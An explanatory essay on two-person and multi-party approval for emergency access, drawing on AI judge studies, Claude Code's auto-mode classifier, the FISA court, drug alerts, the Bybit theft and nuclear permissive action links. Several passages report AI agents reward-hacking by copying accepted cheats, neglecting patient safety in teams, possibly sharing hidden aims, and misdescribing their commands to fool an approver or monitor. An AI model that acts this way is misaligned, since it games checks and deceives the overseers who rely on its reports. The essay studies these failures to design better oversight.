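Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by AI agents. If one AI agent can act as the peer for another, the protection depends on how similar the two agents are.

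A later dispute shows how human reviewers can share an error too. In March 2026, Techzine relayed a *Financial Times* report that Amazon now required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes, after a series of outages. Fortune (2026) reported the following day that Amazon denied this but accepted that AI had played a part in one incident on its retail site. Amazon blamed that incident on an engineer who followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who checked the change against the same wiki might well have approved it.

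### When both holders are AI systems

AI approvers are attractive in an emergency because they answer in seconds at any hour, so *q* is close to zero. But they are likely to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

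Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI judges picking the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation, gives about 1.4 for these three.

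The 10% of shared errors in the earlier example amounts to a correlation of about 0.1. If two approvers each erred 1% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would consent to a wrongful request with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), or about 0.0056. The second approver would then remove less than half the risk, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. Judging responses is a different task from approving emergency access, so the real correlation could be higher or lower.

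Using different companies' models didn't help much in that study, since their errors were about as correlated as those of models from one company. Mixing strong models with weaker open ones gave more independent votes, but on one of the two datasets the three leading models were still right more often than the mixed group. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit from mixing companies. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that same model, in fresh sessions, caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different company's best model caught 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer, not from the variety.

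Two copies of one model make the worst pair of approvers. A forged alert or hidden instruction that deceives one copy has a good chance of deceiving the other, even though their answers can differ because models choose words partly at random. If the model has a hidden aim, every copy probably shares it, and the copies may be able to cooperate without communicating. Copies that run on the same computer also lose the protection of distance, because a program that takes over that computer could control both. The approvers therefore need separate machines with separate administrators.

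AI systems also show something like social shirking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a set limit, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

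The researchers then required a reviewer to accept each coder's part before the coder could finish it. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the project manager. No arrangement reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Those behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for news.

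The most effective arrangement made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, gave it authority to change anyone's work, and had the manager write down the safety requirements first. This suggests that the approver of an emergency grant should judge whether the whole action is safe, rather than check one part, and should have the power to stop the action. The result comes only from tests of Anthropic's models on tasks with a built-in conflict, not from real approval systems.

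Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating instead of neglect. Agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and were told not to write code specifically to get past it. Of agents on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

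Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a copy of the workers' model can be a good approver when the rule is explicit and checking it is its only job. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, where other workers could copy them, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw them cheated anyway.

One wrongful approval could therefore lead to others if AI approvers read each other's decisions. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. When honest agents gave warnings before the system accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warnings came afterwards. Cheating largely stopped carrying over to new problems when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. It would be sensible, then,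 to start each AI approver in a new session and show it the evidence for the current request but no past approvals, although nobody has yet tested this on emergency grants.

Making one of the two holders a person removes some of the shared errors, since a hidden instruction that hijacks a model may have no effect on a human reader. It also brings back the delay and the 5% chance that nobody answers. An organisation can reduce that chance by naming several people, any of whom can consent alongside the AI, but this helps only if they examine the request rather than approve whatever the AI has approved.

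## Approvers who almost always say yes

A second person's consent protects against a bad request only if that person would refuse one. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether an approver would, because most requests are legitimate and even a careful approver rarely refuses. The best-documented case is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may secretly wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists.

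### How a surveillance request reaches a judge

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. Its eleven judges also sit on ordinary federal courts, and each week one of them is on duty in Washington. Chin explains in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* that the court is an anomaly because it ordinarily hears only the government. The target doesn't know about the case, and nobody argues on the target's behalf.

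Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, described the court's part of the procedure in *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013). The government's part comes from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). Together they give these steps:

1. An FBI agent sets out the facts that justify surveillance. Supervisors and lawyers at several levels of the FBI approve the request.
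2. A Justice Department lawyer turns it into an application and sends the court a near-final copy, normally at least seven days before the government wants a decision. The seven-day rule has an exception for cases in which the government has already authorized the surveillance itself because of an emergency.
3. A lawyer on the court's staff examines the copy, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge.
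4. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on. The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the matter.
5. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies the final application, the attorney general or another senior official approves it, and the judge rules. An order against an American can last up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it.

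To approve, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

### The rubber-stamp charge

Clarke reports in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the court denied 11 of the 33,900 requests the government made from 1979 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%. A table by the privacy group EPIC, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, lists no rejections before 2003. Many critics concluded that the court was a rubber stamp. Theodore Ruger, a legal scholar whom Clarke cites, called the government's success rate "unparalleled in any other American court".

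Walton replied that these statistics covered only final applications and left out requests that the government had changed or abandoned, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. In a second letter that October, Walton (2013) gave a first count of such changes. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes to the government's information or the powers it received in 24.4% of matters. Walton warned that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it could require judgement.

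The reply also gave critics new material. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that the court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could look like working too closely with them. Walton had given this as the upper end of a range that started at one or two meetings a month. Such contact may be scrutiny that leads the government to add better evidence to a weak application, or coaching that helps it reword the evidence it already had.

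The courts now publish their own count, which starts from proposed applications and shows many more modifications and denials than the government's. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court approved all 250 that involved electronic surveillance and modified eight of them. The courts counted 257 proposed applications for the same year. The court granted 157 as proposed (61%), modified 82 (32%), denied 15 in part (6%) and denied three in full (1%).

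This count treats a request as denied if the government drops it after hearing that the judge would refuse it, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains in its report for 2024. Modifications include shortening the surveillance or making the government report back to the court. They exclude changes the government makes to its own account of the facts, so the 32% leaves out some of what Walton counted in 2013.

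In 2024 the court granted 74% of such applications as proposed. The fall to 61% could mean that the judges became stricter or the applications weaker. MLex (2026) reported that in March 2026 a former chief judge again denied that the court was a rubber stamp, saying that its judges frequently make agencies modify their requests.

Clarke argues that the approval rate is not good evidence of neglect. Applications take time to prepare, and losing embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, the government knows what the court will accept, and in doubtful cases the court indicates its view in advance. The government therefore has little reason to file a request that the court will reject, whether the court is strict or lax. Approval rates are similar in other proceedings where judges hear only one side. For example, courts approved 99.93% of 50,419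 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps from 1968 to 2012.

Clarke accepts that those courts might be rubber stamps too. But they have a later check that the surveillance court mostly lacks, because prosecutors usually present a criminal wiretap's findings at trial, where the defendant can challenge them. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to hear outside advisers, and it must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law. It made only seven such appointments in 2024, so it still hears only the government's side on routine applications.

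### What the court was not told

In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, described their errors in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (2019), his testimony to a Senate committee. The first application contained seven significant inaccuracies or omissions, and by the last renewal there were 17.

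The applications relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, and the interview cast serious doubt on the reports. The agents did not tell the Justice Department, so the three renewals left this out. All four applications also omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

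The Justice Department later concluded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020). A judge who read the applications more closely would not have found the missing facts, because they were in the FBI's files, but an opposing lawyer might have asked for them. Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had deliberately misled anyone, but he also received no satisfactory explanation.

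The inspector general's office then audited 29 applications that the court had approved between the 2015 and 2019 fiscal years. Under FBI rules, the agent must keep a file with a document supporting every factual claim, and a supervisor must certify that the file supports them all. The FBI could not find the original file for four applications, and the other 25 had apparent errors or poorly supported facts. The Justice Department reported 209 errors to the court and judged four of them material. The files lacked support in another 209 places, but the FBI later found it elsewhere. Of more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete file.

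The department considered nearly all the errors minor, so the audit isn't evidence that many orders were unjustified. It reflects worse on the supervisors, who were supposed to catch such errors during certification, before a judge saw them. The files generally didn't show how thoroughly the supervisors had checked. Their approval may have been more of a rubber stamp than the judge's.

### Why the approval rate proves little

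Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad. A perfect approver would refuse only that one and approve 99.9% of requests, while someone who approves everything without reading it would approve 100%.

In general, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *g* the share of good requests that the approver grants, and *m* the share of bad ones that the approver wrongly grants. The approval rate is then

(1 − *b*)*g* + *bm*.

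When *b* is 0.001, the second term adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the approval rate. That rate therefore depends almost entirely on how the approver treats good requests, but the arrangement's safety depends on *m*.

| Approver | Good requests granted | Bad requests granted | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Reads nothing, approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
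| Reads nothing, refuses one in 1,000 at random | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Catches half the bad requests, wrongly refuses 1% of good ones | 99% | 50% | 98.95% |

A perfect approver has the same approval rate as one who refuses at random. The approver with the lowest rate still approves half of the bad requests, and most of the requests they refuse are good. An organisation that pressed its approvers to refuse more often to look strict could lengthen delays in emergencies without adding protection.

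The court's 11 denials in 33,900 requests amount to one in about 3,100. If that was also the share of bad requests, the court could have caught every one. If one request in 100 was bad, the court denied at most 3% of them, though it may have stopped or repaired others before the final application. Clarke's point about screening also implies that *b* depends on the approver. People stop sending weak requests to an approver known to be strict, so a strict approver may have as high an approval rate as a lax one.

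### Better evidence about an approver

The most direct test is to plant bad requests among the real ones and count how many the approver grants. This measures the miss rate, *m*, even if no one knows how common bad requests are. A fairly small test can be informative, because an approver who misses 10% of bad requests would catch 30 planted ones in a row only about 4% of the time. A perfect score on 30 is therefore good evidence of a miss rate below 10%.

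The planted requests must look like real ones, and someone has to make sure that approving them has no effect. Approvers who know about the tests will probably read more carefully, which is useful, but the results may no longer apply once the tests stop. Some approvers also can't be tested this way. Government lawyers would have to lie to a judge to test the surveillance court.

Another measure is how often the approver demands changes, as in Walton's count. This captures requests that are only partly justified, which are probably more common than requests that deserve outright refusal. But a requester that expects cuts can ask for too much at the start and still get what it wanted after the approver trims the excess. The kind of change therefore matters more than the number of changes. Removing a target or halving the duration of a grant is better evidence of scrutiny than adding a reporting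 requirement that nobody will enforce.

The time an approver spends on a request is useful mainly for identifying approvers who do not read. Someone who approves a long command within two seconds has not examined it, but keeping the request open for ten minutes is little evidence that someone has. Written reasons are harder to fake. The surveillance court keeps its staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes on each application so that the judge who considers a renewal can see the earlier doubts.

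Even these measures would have missed the errors in the Page applications, because the judges could have asked good questions and still received incomplete answers. To find such errors, someone has to compare a sample of approved requests with the underlying evidence, as the inspector general did.

### Prescribing alerts

Hospitals have measured something similar for years. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts badly with another, and the doctor decides whether to go ahead. A systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Later studies of single hospitals fall in the same range. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision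 Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

These figures are less alarming than they look because many of the alerts were wrong or irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of blood-thinning drugs caused about half of all the alerts. The software searched too wide a period for conflicting prescriptions and ignored patients' test results.

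Other overrides were dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors there still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and severe drops in blood pressure. Because the sample came only from these 62 doctors, the error rate among all doctors may have been lower.

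The systematic review supports the argument about approval rates, since studies that found high override rates for the same kind of alert differed widely on how many of the overrides were appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, override rates ranged from 56.3% to 95.6%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. To reduce harm, a hospital would have to find out which alerts are useful and remove the others, so that doctors have a reason to read the ones they still get.

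### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI tool that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. For most of its history, it asked the user by default before running a command that could change something. In August 2026, the company began to replace these prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI system, the classifier, checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones.

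Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with data on human approvers. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Part of the difference must come from the requests themselves, because most commands are routine and a user can reject a plan merely for being inelegant. Still, the 39% is evidence that users are willing to say no when they can understand a request and form an opinion about it.

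Many users also avoided the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Frequent requests for consent had led these users to grant the kind of standing privilege that the requests were meant to prevent.

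Anthropic then ran a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

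The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but these prompts would have been a weak safeguard even for someone who saw one a day.

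The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone, so the human approver added almost nothing. Part of the reason is that the commands the classifier missed tended to be harder for people to catch too. Testers caught about 5% of those 116 commands, well below their 13.6% overall.

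The result calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in removing prompts that interrupt its customers. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. An engineer guarding her employer's live database might do much better. The result is strong evidence that people click through routine prompts, but it doesn't give a catch rate for emergency approvals.

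The classifier's 89% may not carry over to other settings either. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that a previous version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who wrote "clean up the PR", for example, had asked for a tidier set of code changes but had not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier on artificial attacks, and reduced its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%.

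Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

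Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice may be consistent with a catch rate of 13.6%, because a permission prompt in the middle of other work is a poor form of review. A request for emergency access could instead reach the approver as a plan that explains what the system would do, what could go wrong and how long it needs access. The classifier could handle routine actions, so that people would see only the few requests that matter. Auto mode already does a little of this, going back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

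### Approving something other than what the screen shows

Even an attentive approver can consent to the wrong thing. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, in an attack that the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a digital wallet that needed signatures from several people to carry out a transaction. The signers mistakenly approved the theft themselves, so the thieves did not have to steal their keys.

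Bybit's staff reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. The thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the page. The altered page showed Bybit's signers a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets, but the instruction they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet, which gave the thieves control of everything in it. Each signer confirmed on a separate hardware device, but the devices displayed hard-to-interpret technical data that did not plainly reveal the change.

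All the signers made the same error, so more signers reading the same page would not have helped. Most of the measures described above would not have revealed the weakness either. The signers could have caught every planted bad transaction that the page displayed accurately, and spent an hour on this request, and still have approved it.

The remedy is for at least one approver to check the action by a separate route. A signer could copy the raw instruction to another computer, decode it with software from a different supplier, and compare the result with the web page. If the two differ, or if nobody can decode the instruction, the signer refuses to sign. This takes minutes, an acceptable delay when moving a billion dollars. Google's multi-party authorization has a similar gap if the approver reads only the engineer's stated reason and not the commands the engineer will run.

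An AI system that requests emergency access may also write the description that the approver reads. A defender AI might describe its commands as isolating an infected server when they would also give it control of the accounts of everyone who uses that server.

Anthropic designed its classifier to see the user's messages and the exact commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot talk it into approving something. The classifier also doesn't see the files and web pages Claude has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When Anthropic let it see both the explanations and the files and web pages, it became worse at catching actions that went too far.

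The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user did not name, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or invented it. This would matter more in an emergency, because an approver who sees only the commands can't tell whether there is an attack. The approver would need to see both the exact commands the defender AI proposes to run and evidence of the attack from sensors or logs that the AI can't alter.

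## Locks that open only with a code held elsewhere

Refusing a request achieves little if the person can go ahead anyway. American weapons designers addressed this problem with the *permissive action link* (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inoperable until someone enters the right code. The soldiers who guard and carry the weapon don't have the code. Their superiors release it only when they are prepared to let the weapon be used, so the release gives the soldiers both permission to use the weapon and the ability to do so.

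### The sentry and the armed aircraft

In the 1950s the United States began to station nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war with the Soviet Union. American law forbade foreign governments to possess these weapons, so they stayed in American "custody". NATO's military headquarters took this to mean that nobody could obtain a weapon without an act of force, but never specified how much force, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). During 1960, allied planes and missiles went on alert with complete American weapons aboard. Some missiles needed two keys to launch, one held by an American officer and one by an allied officer. According to the history, American custody of these missiles "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

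Late that year, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one airfield, Agnew found German fighter-bombers carrying American bombs, guarded by a young American soldier. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs, according to the recollection that Gizmodo Australia retells.

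The committee accused the Defense Department of violating both the letter and the spirit of the law, and recommended PALs for every weapon in NATO Europe. The report came out just as John F. Kennedy became president. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council gave the work top priority in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

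### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy based the order on a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who wrote that a lock could serve any of four purposes, each technically harder to achieve than the one before.

| Objective | What Wiesner expected of the first locks |
|---|---|
| Stop a single disturbed individual | Existing safeguards already did this in part, and locks would add "probably decisive" protection |
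| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Wiesner left this question out of the review |
| Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat | Locks would "certainly deter" it |
| Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it | Locks could not fully do this until designers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock |

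The objectives get harder partly because the adversary has more time and skill. A lock may stop a disturbed soldier, who may have a few minutes before someone intervenes, but only delay an army that captures the weapon and can have engineers work on it for months.

Wiesner accepted imperfect equipment because it was available. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On bombs that could not easily be fitted with one, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a missile small enough for use near the front line, had no solution yet. Wiesner estimated that the full programme would cost about $23 million and take until August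 1964.

### Codes, tries and tampering

The details of PALs are still secret, but their general design is public. A Los Alamos design from January 1961 placed a decoder deep inside the weapon and connected it by cable to a socket the crew could reach. The decoder kept the arming circuits open, so no current could flow, until it received the right code.

A four-digit code can be protected by *split knowledge*, where two people each know half the digits. But someone who knows two of the digits needs at most 100 tries to find the rest, while a stranger would need up to 10,000. At ten seconds per try, that takes 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. A threshold scheme avoids this problem. To split the code 7291, for example, an administrator could give one person a random number, say 4650, and the other person 2641, the number that must be added to get 7291. Neither number alone narrows down the code.

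Engineers labelled later locks by category. Categories A and B used four digits, C and D six, and F twelve. Category C limited the number of wrong attempts, as did some late B models. Category D accepted several codes, so one message could unlock a chosen group of weapons, and other codes could be used for training or to disable a weapon. Limiting attempts matters at least as much as lengthening the code. If a lock allows *t* attempts at a code of *L* digits, a guesser succeeds with probability *t*/10ᴸ. For a hypothetical limit of ten attempts, the probability is one in 1,000 for four digits and one in 100,000 for six. Without a limit, someone trying a new code every ten seconds would open a six-digit lock within 116 days.

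A code lock alone does not stop a thief who ignores the keypad and rewires the weapon. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and began to design a weapon that would stop working if anyone interfered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this was feasible. In the category D and F designs, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, concluded from public sources that people could bypass the early locks with difficulty, but apparently could not bypass category F locks.

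Some current American weapons also have an "active protection system", which, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, automatically damages or destroys critical parts when it detects tampering. Others let the crew disable the weapon by hand.

The general principle is that *bypassing the lock should destroy the power it guards*. An ordinary safe doesn't work this way, because a burglar who cuts through the door finds the money intact. To achieve this, the lock has to block something that every use of the weapon requires. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, draws the same lesson for computers, where he says designers should find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. A password screen in front of a patient's file fails this test if an administrator can copy the file off the disk. Encryption does better, because the copied file is useless without the key.

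The principle suits only things that the owner would rather lose than see misused. It also lets a saboteur easily disable a weapon by entering wrong codes until it locks. An owner with thousands of bombs can accept losing one this way, but a hospital could not use a record system that erased itself after a clumsy override.

### What the locks cost in readiness

The armed forces resisted PALs. Bellovin writes that officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock would make weapons less reliable. The original name, "prohibited action link", was also a problem, and "prohibited" later became "permissive".

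Wiesner's memo answered the worry about reliability in two ways. The equipment was simple and should not make the weapon itself any more likely to fail. A weapon would fail if the code never arrived, but headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire. The lock therefore kept a crew from firing without an order, but changed little for a crew that was going to wait for one anyway.

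The memo also noted that officers at any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, a president could release it to the American custodian with the unit in the field, which would restore the readiness and the weaker control of 1962. Control could therefore be tight in peacetime and looser as war approached. But anyone who receives the code can use it until someone changes the lock, which may be impossible during a war. War on the Rocks argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need control to keep the war from spreading.

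The generals came to support the locks when they saw that they could now place weapons near the front line with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The locks made each weapon safer but also encouraged the army to keep weapons in more dangerous places, much like the overcompensation that Sagan described.

Installation was slow. In 1974, when two NATO members (apparently Greece and Turkey) were close to war, some American weapons in those countries still had no PAL. In 1981, half of the PALs in service were still mechanical combination locks.

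### The eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in the United States, but Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, believed he had made sure that they had locks too. These locks were in the launch system, not inside the warhead. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reported that the Air Force had installed them but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*), recalled that crews followed a checklist that included making sure the panel showed only zeros. When Blair told McNamara about this three decades later, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

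The military denied the story to Congress. As reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), its statement said that an eight-zero code had never been used to enable a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered with documents:

- A 1973 manual says that under normal conditions the code switches "will be set at 00000000". The launch checklist told a crew member to turn the enable switch, and had no step for entering a code.
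- A revised checklist from 1978 does have such a step.
- Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres, so that crews would no longer have an "independent launch capability". From then on the code would arrive with the launch order.

The phrase "under normal conditions" could allow for a different setting in wartime, but a checklist without a step for changing the setting makes that unlikely. The command's history is stronger evidence. It records that the code was kept inside the control centres until 1977, so crews needed nothing from outside to unlock the missiles, whatever the digits were. The main restraint on crews was the two-person launch procedure, and Blair says crew members routinely broke the two-person rule by sleeping on duty.

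Strategic Air Command made the change because it had decided to let one officer nap during a shift, and with only one person awake, it needed the lock to work. It allowed naps because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts. As in Europe, commanders accepted the restriction when it gave them something they wanted.

Blair believed the command worried more that a lock might block a real order than that somemight launch a missile without authorization. A commander with those priorities has reason to leave the lock open, and officials in Washington who know only that the lock exists can trust it for years. An inspector could have exposed the problem in minutes by asking a crew, during an exercise, to unlock a missile without a code from headquarters.

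### Authority given in advance

A coded lock is dangerous to its owner if an enemy can kill everyone who holds the code. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes secret American studies that concluded a few Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending orders. President Dwight Eisenhower had already taken the opposite approach in the 1950s by giving commanders permission before the emergency, which historians call *predelegation*.

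Advance permission to use nuclear weapons began in April 1956, when air defence forces were allowed to use them against bombers attacking the United States, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the broader instructions that followed by 1959. These allowed certain top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, to use nuclear weapons if an enemy made a major attack on the United States or on large American forces abroad, and they could not reach the president or had no time to. The authority lasted only until they could communicate with the president or a successor.

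Eisenhower edited the draft instructions to prevent commanders from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation", and wanted only six or seven of them to read the text. The instructions still left much to the judgement of the commander, who decided whether the conditions for using the permission were met, as a doctor does with a break-glass override, but no later review could undo a nuclear strike. A non-nuclear attack could also meet the conditions, so if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war.

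In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative", but Kennedy left the instructions in place. Another set of standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, so China would have been hit even if only the Soviet Union had attacked. In October 1968 all of Lyndon Johnson's advisers at a meeting on the orders recommended revising them. Johnson agreed and told commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces.

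Later presidents reduced the delegated authority further, and the last formal delegation seems to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that people gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The benefits had shrunk because better early warning and better links between the president and the forces made a commander less likely to face an attack without orders.

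Locks can also be used with advance permission. If a general with that permission also holds the codes, the locks no longer restrain him, but they still stop a pilot or a sentry.

### Why submarines relied on procedure

For decades, American missile submarines did not require an outside code. They had no foreign crews, and thieves could hardly reach them at sea. Sending them messages was also difficult. Bellovin notes that the slowest radio link to a submerged submarine carried about one bit a minute. A random twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to send that way, though submarines can receive faster signals nearer the surface.

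The navy relied instead on a procedure that needed several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. This protected against one rogue officer, but not against a crew that agreed to act together or believed a false message. By 1997 the navy had finished fitting coded controls to its submarine missiles, and crews now need an authorization code from outside the submarine to launch.

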